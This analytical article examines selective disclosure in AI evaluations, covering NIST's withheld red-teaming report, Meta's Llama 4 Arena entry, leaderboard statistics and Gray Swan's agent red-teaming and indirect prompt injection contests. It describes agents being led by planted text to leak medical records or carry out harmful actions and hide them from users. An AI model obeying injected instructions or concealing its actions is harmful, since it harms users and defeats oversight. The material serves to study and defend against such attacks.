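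Humane Intelligence organised this exercise too. 457 people enrolled in an online qualifier, and the organisers chose the team for Arlington from the 30 highest scorers (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). The companies had applied to take part. One aim was to assess each model's vulnerabilities and its provider's "AI security posture", so the report may well have judged the companies individually, which the published reports from 2023 and Singapore did not.

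NIST never published the report. The public learned about the exercise mainly from an August 2025 WIRED article, which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises. Participants attacked Meta's Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, an avatar generator from Synthesia and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Llama, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English.

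Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the authorities withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report never came out, notes the date, January 2025, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

The political explanation fits what happened next. The exercise had used NIST's list of AI risks, which included disinformation. In July 2025 the new administration called for similar red teaming, but it also ordered NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. One anonymous participant suspected that hostility to diversity programmes had kept the report from being published. If so, the report was held back because of the subjects the testers had covered, and it mattered little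 whose products they had broken.

None of these accounts mentions pressure from the companies. All four had volunteered, and their representatives attended. The companies stood to gain from silence, since a published report would have listed flaws in their systems. They had less reason to worry about being ranked, because an avatar generator and a security system don't compete for the same customers.

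A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. Industry lobbying played a large part in both, but the comparison is not evidence that AI companies lobbied, and the employee was not reported as accusing any of them. The accounts are also anonymous and second-hand, so they support the political explanation without ruling out others.

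Withholding the report didn't protect all four companies equally. In the press coverage, the example that named a product was about Llama, the best known of the four, while The Decoder attributed other failures only to "other systems". A full report might have spread the embarrassment more evenly. Two months after WIRED's article, Kennedy and colleagues still didn't name the companies and called their government partner "undisclosed", although they thanked their colleagues at NIST.

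### Who entered and what came out

| Exercise | Whose products | Who knew the names | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2024 | Ai2 | Everyone, from the start | Raw data and a corrected model card |
| CAMLIS, October 2024 | Meta, Anote, Synthesia, Robust Intelligence | The public, through the press | No official report; a total of 139 methods, through the press |
| Singapore, November and December 2024 | Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, AI Singapore | Everyone, but testers saw code names | Scores by language and type of bias, none by model |

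Ai2 was the only developer whose full results were public, and no rival took part in its event. Singapore named the four rival companies in its exercise but published nothing that would help a customer choose between them. A newspaper could still name all four when reporting a bad average score.

Anyone can download four of the models entered, OLMo, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION, so their developers could not have prevented outsiders from testing them. If they had stayed away, they would have lost the credit for taking part and avoided very little. Anthropic is the exception among the makers of language models, because Claude runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control. It still entered, but the event was about stereotypes and published no score for Claude.

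## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by how much people like their answers, not how well they resist attack. It has produced the best-documented case of selective submission among rival AI companies. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score there for an unreleased version of its Llama 4 model. The organisers in Singapore had named four models but had not published the models' scores. Arena publishes a score for every model it lists, so a company has much more to gain there from entering the right version.

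### How votes become a score

LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By spring 2025 the site had collected about three million votes.

Counting wins alone would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength β and sets the chance that A beats B at:

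P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescales them:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64 per cent of their contests, and one 10 points ahead only 51.4 per cent. Few users would notice a 10-point gap, but it can move a model several places in the ranking when many scores are close together.

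Companies can also test models on the site before launching them. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published let a company enter an unreleased model under a code name, learn its score privately and withdraw it. The public ranking was supposed to include only models that outsiders could use.

### Meta's experimental version

In early April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Maverick quickly took second place on the leaderboard, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison, in *llama 4*, reproduces, credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating that the site's scores resemble.)

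A careful reader could work out from this that the 1417 score belonged to a special version, but many people missed it and were puzzled when the Maverick they could use behaved very differently from the one on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called the wording "sneaky" and criticized Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result.

The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that people could judge for themselves. They said in a statement, reprinted by Willison (2025), that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected companies to and had not been open enough about customising the model to appeal to human voters. They promised to revise their rules and added the released version of Maverick to the site. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard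 tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal and that older systems ranked above some widely used Anthropic models.

Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found this reply evasive, but noted that Chatbot Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, also denied a separate accusation, that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks, but this doesn't explain why the advertised and released versions were different models.

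Meta's labelling counts in its favour, since a company set on deceiving people would probably not have written "experimental" in its own announcement. But the label did little to inform people who saw only the ranking, as with AV-Comparatives' note about Qihoo's special version and people who saw only the award. Chatbot Arena's operators share the blame. They later wrote that they had always published results only for publicly available models, but they had listed this version, which was not publicly available.

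### Twenty-seven versions under code names

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard between January and March 2025, before it launched Llama 4. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's on the same site.

The researchers identified the versions with a script that collected 5,864 contests, about 150 a day, and asked the unnamed models questions such as "Who are you?" If a model consistently named the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company. They recorded 73 answers in which a model code-named "kronus" named Meta as its maker. To avoid disturbing the ranking, they voted only for ties. The site also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

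The count of 27 versions is probably about right, although this method can go wrong. For two of the versions, the researchers had only one answer each. A model may also misidentify itself. Some of the operators' own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Another company's model built on Llama could likewise look like one of Meta's. But the operators know who submitted what, and they did not dispute the number in their published reply. They also confirmed that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

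Google had ten private versions on the site in the same months, and Amazon had seven. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their snapshot coincided with Meta's launch, so it may exaggerate how unusual Meta was. They suspect that rivals had been doing the same for some time. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A company can hardly develop a new model in a week, so Google probably had several versions ready. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what one would expect from two companies competing for first place. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* replaces Meta's name with "one provider".

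Nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard knows how the 27 versions scored. They may have included early drafts, versions of Scout and tests of a single ingredient. Meta is documented to have tested many versions and advertised the score of one it did not release. It is reasonable to infer, though not documented, that Meta picked this version because it had the highest score.

### Entering the same model twice

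Singh and colleagues couldn't see Meta's scores, so they ran their own experiment. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

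The researchers then simulated a company that enters many versions and publishes only the best. With 20 versions that differed somewhat in quality, the best score was about 50 points higher than with a single entry. One of the paper's summaries still gives an earlier estimate of about 100 points for ten versions.

Private testing also gives companies more data, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt visitors send to it, and each extra version receives more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. The site also showed some models far more often than others. One Google model appeared in 34 per cent of the contests the researchers sampled on the day it was shown most, while the smaller company Reka never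 exceeded 3.3 per cent.

The prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. About 7 per cent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To estimate how useful such data are, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Another AI model judged their answers to 500 difficult prompts from the site.

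| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 per cent | 66.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 42.7 per cent | 64.4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 49.9 per cent | 65.9 per cent |

The model got much better at answering the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, but no better on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This resembles overfitting to Arena, although such a test is a poor measure of everything else people want from a chatbot. A fairer comparison would have used open-ended prompts from people who had never visited the site.

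### The operators' reply

The operators answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which takes the criticisms one at a time.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let selected companies test many versions | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 |
| Big companies got preferential treatment | Anyone could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and big companies simply develop more models |
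| Private testing can add 100 points | It adds about 11 after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies got different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the scores are consistent |
| Open models got less than 9 per cent of the data | The figure is 40.9 per cent if models such as Llama and Google's Gemma are included |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112 per cent | The test used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so it was not Arena |

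LMArena's reply is strongest on the numbers. The revised paper gives open-weight and fully open-source models together 38.6 per cent of the data, which is close to LMArena's figure. The 112 per cent is the relative rise from 23.5 to 49.9 in the training experiment, and nobody knows how many points that would add on the real leaderboard.

LMArena is less convincing on whether everyone knew the rules. Its 2024 policy allowed companies to test unreleased models but did not say that one company could test a couple of dozen at once. In the same reply, LMArena promised to say so explicitly in future, effectively conceding that the policy had been unclear. It also noted that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had tested none before that year, and some of the nine were entries in the researchers' experiment.

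LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, but its critics are also right that a company exploits that margin when it can enter repeatedly and keep the best result.

### Luck and choice

Suppose a company tests N equally good versions, and each measured score is the same true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best score is below x only if all N scores are, which happens with probability F(x)^N, where F(x) is the probability that a single score is below x. On average, the best score exceeds the true score by about 1.54s when N is 10 and about 2.0s when N is 27.

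Singh and colleagues estimate that s is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, assuming evenly matched opponents. This gives 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after the site's current minimum of 1,000 votes.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | After 3,000 votes each | After 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
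| 3 | 0.85s | 5 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.0s | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 14 points | 25 points |

If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good and had each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would have raised the best score by about 13 points. LMArena largely agrees with Singh and colleagues about the size of this effect. For 50 versions, its simulation gives 11 points, and the approximation they use gives nearly 18.

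They do disagree about versions that really differ. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 21 points (the square root of 20² + 6.3²), and the best of them beats the average by about 42 points. Most of that lead is real, because real differences account for about nine-tenths of the variance. On average, the winner is 38 points better than a typical version, and the other 4 points of its lead are luck that new votes will remove.

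The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the critics' simulation lumped the two effects together. It argues that choosing between versions that differ is no problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is a good argument if the company releases the winner, since users then get the version that voters preferred. Singh and colleagues answer that a company allowed only one entry can have better models on average and still rank lower. That is true, but it is a stronger argument for giving every company the same number of tries than for banning private tests.

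The 38 points also measure only how much more Arena's visitors liked the answers. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, grew suspicious of the rankings when a Gemini model that disappointed him in use ranked far above everything else, while a Claude model he found excellent ranked much lower. This is one person's experience, but he had no obvious stake in the dispute.

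The operators' defence doesn't cover what Meta did. Meta advertised one version's score and released a different version, so users did not get the model that voters had preferred.

### What the site changed

The operators acted on some of the criticism within months. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, LMArena told all companies that they could test several versions before release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, all the votes behind the public ranking. That month the site began giving less weight to contests involving models that had appeared often.

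In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a score as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The rule it adopted on 18 September 2025 is broader. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model tested anonymously and then released gets a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for lucky scores if the new votes eventually outweigh or replace the old ones. The site can replace old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason for the change.

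Another change addresses the Llama 4 problem. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company that wanted a score before general release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. If they differed, Arena would remove the model from the leaderboard. The policy doesn't describe how Arena would detect a difference. Anyone could download Maverick and see that it behaved differently from the version Arena tested, but a small change would be hard to prove in a model that runs only on its maker's servers.

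The April policy also let a company choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, when it entered a released model. A company could have used this to make its entry chattier than the product without altering the model. The version in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes this permission, but it does not forbid the practice.

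Companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and the site doesn't have to disclose how many they tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for every private score to be published and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. With three equally good versions, the boost from luck would fall from 2.0s to 0.85s. Arena has adopted neither proposal, which is commercially understandable because private feedback is a large part of what it offers companies, and they would run fewer trials if they had to publish every one.

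### Publishing the lowest attack rate

In an attack contest, a lab would want the lowest of several attack success rates instead of the highest of several scores, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. If a lab's model has a true rate of 4 per cent per attempt and attackers make 1,000 independent attempts on each version, the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 0.62 percentage points. A lab that enters ten equally good versions and publishes the best result will report about 3 per cent on average, and one that enters 27 will report about 2.8. A rival with a true rate of 3 per cent that entered only once would look worse than the lab with 27 entries more often than not.

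With 10,000 attempts on each version, the best of 27 would still come out at about 3.6 per cent. Real contests are noisier than this calculation assumes, because attempts are not independent and one gifted attacker who spends an afternoon on a particular version can change its result considerably. Arena's remedy of waiting for more votes is also hard to apply, because a two-week contest produces no new attempts after it closes.

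Choosing between versions that really differ is harmless if the lab ships the most resistant one. But a model can resist attacks by refusing many requests, including ordinary ones, which customers dislike, so the version that does best in a contest may be one the lab would never want to sell. On Arena, by contrast, a company has at least some commercial reason to release the version that voters like.

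Since attack contests also accept models before release, their organisers need rules against both problems. Luck is the easier one to address, because the organiser can require each lab to name a single scored entry before the first attack and refuse withdrawals afterwards. Arena already has a similar rule for released models, which stops companies from pausing or ending a test once it has begun. If a lab wants to try several versions first, the organiser can let it do so privately, then score the chosen version only on new attempts. In the example, that would bring the average result back to 4 per cent. Publishing every version's result, or at least the number of versions tried, would also let readers allow for luck themselves.

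None of these rules would have stopped Meta from entering one experimental model and releasing another. To prevent that, or to catch an AI lab copying Qihoo, the organiser needs to have the lab sign a declaration of what it entered, then rerun some attacks on the public service after launch. The rerun costs money and may annoy a sponsor, but without it the organiser must rely on the lab's declaration.

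## The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge: seven models stay anonymous

In March 2025, Gray Swan was running a contest in which people attacked 22 AI models for money. A month after the contest closed, Gray Swan published how often attacks on each model succeeded, but it named only 15 of the models because the labs behind the other seven had asked it not to name theirs.

The contest ran from 8 March to 6 April. Its main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also put up prize money. Players attacked agents named after stars and constellations. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent was a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and the player had to get it to reveal someone else's records. Players could attack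 an agent by talking to it or through indirect prompt injection. New scenarios arrived in four waves.

Almost 2,000 people took part, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper Gray Swan and AISI published in July. They made about 1.8 million attempts, counting each chat as one, and about 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario.

### Prizes and judges

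Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a prize fund of $171,800. Half went to the players with the most breaks. Most of the rest was either divided among players according to their number of breaks or awarded to the first player to break a model in all of a wave's scenarios. A player could score only once per scenario on each model. The top five players tied on 924 breaks, which is exactly the total for breaking 21 models in all 44 scenarios, so they had probably run out of targets.

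Another $10,000 went to players who caught models refusing harmless requests. But the results table had no figures for these refusals, so readers could not see whether the leading models' robustness came with more of them.

Computer programs and a panel of three language models judged the attacks. Players who disagreed with a verdict could appeal to a stronger model and then to AISI staff. The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, was also a judge, but Gray Swan (2025) announced its involvement only on 2 April, four days before the challenge ended.

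Having a government body settle appeals made it harder for a company to skew the results. But players appealed only when the judge rejected an attack, so appeals didn't catch the ones it wrongly accepted. According to the paper, some accepted attacks met the letter of the rules without making the model misbehave in the intended way. These errors raise the published rates, though there is no sign that they hurt one company more than another.

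### The May table

Gray Swan (2025) published these results on 9 May. The rate is successful attacks divided by chats.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Chats (rounded) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | Anthropic | 110,000 | 1.47 per cent |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 119,000 | 1.61 per cent |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 98,000 | 1.85 per cent |
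| 4 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 100,000 | 2.41 per cent |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 92,000 | 2.44 per cent |
| 6 | o3 | OpenAI | 14,000 | 2.50 per cent |
| 7 | o1 | OpenAI | 81,000 | 2.56 per cent |
| 8 | GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI | 95,000 | 2.58 per cent |
| 9 | "Spica" | Anonymous | 106,000 | 2.99 per cent |
| 10 | "Arcturus" | Anonymous | 102,000 | 3.39 per cent |
| 11 | Command R | Cohere | 103,000 | 3.72 per cent |
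| 12 | "Pollux" | Anonymous | 82,000 | 3.79 per cent |
| 13 | "Andromeda" | Anonymous | 80,000 | 4.06 per cent |
| 14 | "Castor" | Anonymous | 83,000 | 4.09 per cent |
| 15 | Grok 2 | xAI | 84,000 | 4.15 per cent |
| 16 | o3-mini | OpenAI | 73,000 | 4.23 per cent |
| 17 | "Fomalhaut" | Anonymous | 78,000 | 4.40 per cent |
| 18 | "Orion" | Anonymous | 35,000 | 4.64 per cent |
| 19 | o3-mini-high | OpenAI | 64,000 | 4.75 per cent |
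| 20 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 57,000 | 5.89 per cent |
| 21 | Pixtral Large | Mistral | 66,000 | 6.23 per cent |
| 22 | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 76,000 | 6.49 per cent |

These models are long out of date, and the table is now interesting for who is missing from it. Some of the ranks meant little even at the time, because only 0.17 percentage points separate fourth place from eighth, and o3 and Orion joined late and faced far fewer attempts. According to the paper, the late start may have inflated o3's rate. Presumably this is because players already had weeks of practice and working attacks to try on it. The same could be true of Orion.

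### A 2 per cent coincidence

All seven anonymous models are outside the top eight. To see how surprising that is, suppose that someone had picked the seven at random from the 22. There are C(22,7) = 170,544 ways to do this, and C(14,7) = 3,432 of them avoid the top eight. The probability is therefore

3,432 / 170,544 ≈ 2.0 per cent

This looks like good evidence that labs hid their weaker models. It is actually quite poor evidence.

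One problem is that nobody would have thought to test the top eight before seeing the table. The anonymous models are also missing from the bottom four places, which a lab hiding its failures would most want to conceal. A test that uses all the ranks shows little difference between the anonymous and named models. The anonymous models have an average rank of 13.3, compared with 11.5 if anonymity were random, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40 per cent of the time. When the chats are pooled, the attack success rate is 3.8 per cent against the anonymous models and 3.3 per cent against the named ones.

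The calculation also treats the seven models as seven separate decisions, when a lab probably makes one decision for everything it enters. All of the top eight come from Anthropic or OpenAI. Suppose eight companies took part and two of them, chosen at random, kept all their models anonymous. The chance that neither was Anthropic or OpenAI would be C(6,2)/C(8,2) = 15/28, or 54 per cent, so the pattern would not be surprising.

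Gray Swan wrote that the seven would stay anonymous "at this time upon lab request", but did not say when the labs asked. The date also matters. A lab that asked in February, before anyone had attacked its model, was not reacting to its score, though it may have had a fair idea of how it would do. If it asked in April, after seeing the results, it was disclosing selectively, as the theory predicts. Organisers could easily remove this uncertainty by making each lab choose whether to be named before the first attack and publishing the date of the choice.

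### Who the seven might be

The table names models from six companies. The July paper lists those six plus Google DeepMind and Amazon. If both lists are right, every model those two companies had in the contest was among the anonymous seven. Presumably both companies asked for this, though that is inferred from the two lists rather than documented.

Zou, the paper's lead author, mentioned ten labs in his talk that December, which would leave two more companies unidentified. But he was probably rounding up, since he also mentioned 50 agents and more than two million attempts.

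If the inference holds, anonymity hid less than the labs might have hoped, because readers can still tell that Google's models did worse than all four of Anthropic's named models and four of OpenAI's six. The anonymous models' rates run from 2.99 to 4.64 per cent, so the comparison holds whichever of them were Google's.

The seven may not all belong to Google and Amazon. According to the paper, several models in the contest had not yet been released, and any of the labs might have entered one. For a later experiment, the researchers tested 19 models, including every publicly available model from the contest and at least two newcomers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. So at most 17 of the contest's 22 models were publicly available by then, and at least five were not. That minimum falls to three if the researchers counted the two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one model and did the same for o3-mini.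 The named models were all available by then, so the unavailable ones must be among the anonymous seven.

A lab has a reason to keep an unreleased model's name out of a table, whatever its score. Naming the model would announce a product early, or attach a bad score to an early version that the lab later improved or dropped. OpenAI's o3 was also unreleased during the contest, but OpenAI had launched it by the time the table was published.

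Secrecy about new products may not explain all seven, however. The paper also reports successful attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which Google was already selling. It does not list them among the newcomers, so they were probably in the contest, which would make them three of the anonymous models. Google had no launch to protect with these models, but it may have had a blanket policy for everything it entered, or may not have wanted to appear below its two main rivals.

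All seven anonymous models did better than the Meta and Mistral models at the bottom, and five also beat xAI's Grok 2, so anonymity wasn't hiding a disastrous result. Grossman's and Milgrom's argument for disclosure applied only weakly here. Gray Swan had already named the worst models, so a lab with a middling result could stay silent without anyone confusing its model with Llama.

Meta and Mistral may never have had the choice to stay anonymous. Anyone can download the models in the last three places, so Gray Swan could enter them without their makers' help. A lab that supplies an unreleased model has something to bargain with, and an organiser can easily offer anonymity in return. If that happened, the labs that cooperated most with the contest got the most protection from its results.

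### What the sponsors got

The prize fund comes to less than $3 per successful attack, while one working exploit of a coding agent at Pwn2Own in 2026 could earn $40,000. The two kinds of work are very different, but a lab could reasonably consider the contest good value.

Gray Swan gave the co-sponsoring labs the full attack dataset, including attacks on their rivals' models, so they could build tests from it and check their next models. Gray Swan thanked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and unnamed "other labs" for sponsorship, so outsiders don't know everyone who received the data.

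The researchers also used the attacks to build a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming). They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge, then took up to five good ones for each combination of scenario and model, which gave them 4,700. The maximum was 44 × 22 × 5 = 4,840, so nearly every model had about five convincing failures in nearly every scenario. A single query from this set was enough to break a model in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also highly vulnerable, although nobody had written the attacks for them.

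The researchers planned to publish test cases but run ART as a private leaderboard, refreshed with attacks from later contests. They gave two sound reasons for keeping it private: labs might overfit to known attacks, and criminals might use them.

But the sponsors already had the attacks, because ART's original 4,700 came from the dataset that Gray Swan was giving them. Keeping the benchmark private therefore withheld it from everyone except the labs with the most reason to want a good score. Gray Swan described the data as material for testing and did not say whether the labs could also train on it. There is no evidence that any sponsor did. Still, when a sponsor does better on ART than a non-sponsor, an outsider can't tell how much of the gap comes from having had the data. This became important once labs began to publish ART scores for their own models and their rivals'.

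Refreshing the benchmark helps only if the labs haven't already seen the new attacks. If sponsors of each later contest also receive its data, they will always have an advantage over labs that don't pay.

### An organiser with two kinds of customer

Gray Swan sells to the labs it ranks. Its sales page *Test Safety at Scale* offers them testing before launch, with findings they can "cite in system cards, safety reports, and regulatory submissions". Another sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, is aimed at companies whose safety claims "need to survive public scrutiny". Gray Swan's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* lists system cards that draw on its research, all of them for Anthropic's Claude models.

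Gray Swan also sells to businesses that use AI. Its *Latest News* describes Shade, which attacks a customer's systems automatically, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects them while they run. The company raised $40 million to expand this part of its business.

A company that earns money from labs has a reason to go easy on them, while one that sells protection benefits if every model looks easy to break. The only conclusion that suits both businesses is that all models are vulnerable and no single lab is to blame. The July paper leans this way, concluding that "additional defenses are needed", and Gray Swan sells such defences. The conclusion is well supported, since every model failed in every scenario, but it is also the one the contest's funders would find easiest to accept.

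Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan and is one of the paper's authors, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. Gray Swan had already faced a question about personal ties in July 2024, because its adviser Dan Hendrycks was associated with SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law. Gray Swan (2024) responded that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet its auditing rules.

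None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone, and some of the evidence suggests it didn't. OpenAI was a sponsor and had a Gray Swan founder on its board, yet two of its models are named, in 16th and 19th place. Players did not know which model they were attacking, and under the rules the organisers could disqualify anyone who tried to find out. To help a sponsor, the organisers would have had to choose scenarios or set up the models in that sponsor's favour, which is possible but fairly crude with several rival sponsors watching.

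That rivalry is the best argument for letting labs pay. People would doubt the result of a contest that one lab both funded and won, but when three competitors fund it, each has a reason to object if another gets special treatment, much as Qihoo's competitors drew attention to its special version. The money also buys better attacks. Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, offered $40,000 and drew 631 participants. The 2025 contest offered about four times as much and drew roughly three times as many people. Governments could pay instead, and AISI did cover part of the funding, but a government can also shelve an inconvenient report, as happened with NIST's.

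Rivalry between the sponsors does less to prevent favours that benefit them all. Every sponsor benefits if anonymity is available on request, and every sponsor benefits from getting data that non-sponsors lack, so none has much reason to complain. Gray Swan also needs the labs to come back. Nobody has documented a lab threatening to withdraw its money over a bad result, but an organiser planning next year's contest would be aware of that risk without being threatened.

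Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that people were questioning the independence of outside evaluators generally. Evaluators can partly address this concern by publishing their funding figures. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce discloses each year what share of its revenue comes from AI developers and their staff. In 2025, 32 per cent came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as donations, and nothing came from the companies themselves. These shares are substantial, but disclosing them lets readers decide how far to discount Transluce's findings. Transluce also commits to disclosing when a developer has paid for an evaluation. Comparable figures for Gray Swan would be more useful than any assurance of independence.

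### The $300,000 relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with its largest prize fund so far. Kahn reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 fund for a contest on indirect prompt injection. Fredrikson, the chief executive, told him that labs had made their models substantially more robust since 2024 and that attacking agents now took much more technical skill. Fewer people were able and willing to do it, and Gray Swan had to work to keep its community from shrinking. As models improve, such contests need bigger prizes, and the labs that make the models are the obvious sponsors.

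Six weeks later Gray Swan launched its public ranking, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. The press release, published in IT Business Net as *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026), contrasts the company's public evaluations with its private work for labs. Gray Swan funds the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy.

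This is an improvement on 2025, but the labs' money is still involved. Although Gray Swan may pay to run the benchmarks, it says the attacks it tests with come from its contests, and labs have paid for prizes in those contests. Nvidia, whose models are in the ranking, also helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks.

Nvidia got no obvious favour in return, since Gray Swan named an Nvidia model as the easiest to break in the November contest. The day after the launch, however, Gray Swan added a benchmark result for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The label suggests that this version is the Nvidia model with Gray Swan's own protection added. If so, Gray Swan is now ranking its own work alongside that of the labs.

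Players have a stake in this too. In 2025 Gray Swan assured them that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks" and that they were directly helping the labs. It now tells customers, in *Research-First AI Security*, that the contest platform "powers everything we do". Both statements can be true if the company uses the attacks to test its products but not to train them. Players who spent a month breaking models for a share of $171,800 might reasonably want to know whether that is the case.

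## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: do labs overfit to known attacks?

Gray Swan held its next big contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, over three weeks in the last quarter of 2025. Its 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 per cent of their attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian named every model when announcing the results in March 2026, including Google's, although Google had probably kept its models anonymous in the spring 2025 contest. Nobody has explained the change publicly, but the labs had released these models by March 2026, so the results could no longer affect their launches.

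Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since, which makes it the best place to check whether labs overfit to an event.

### Harmful and hidden

The contest had 41 scenarios, but the scenario totals below exclude the four from a pilot round. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary job, such as handling email, shopping, editing code or operating a computer, and let the participant plant text in something the agent would read. Each attempt was one chat. Participants saw code names instead of model names, and the site shuffled the code names for each participant, so nobody could easily single out a company they disliked.

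An attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. This rule lowered every model's rate, but some more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in 53 per cent of those cases, which gives its rate of 8.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24 per cent of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts.

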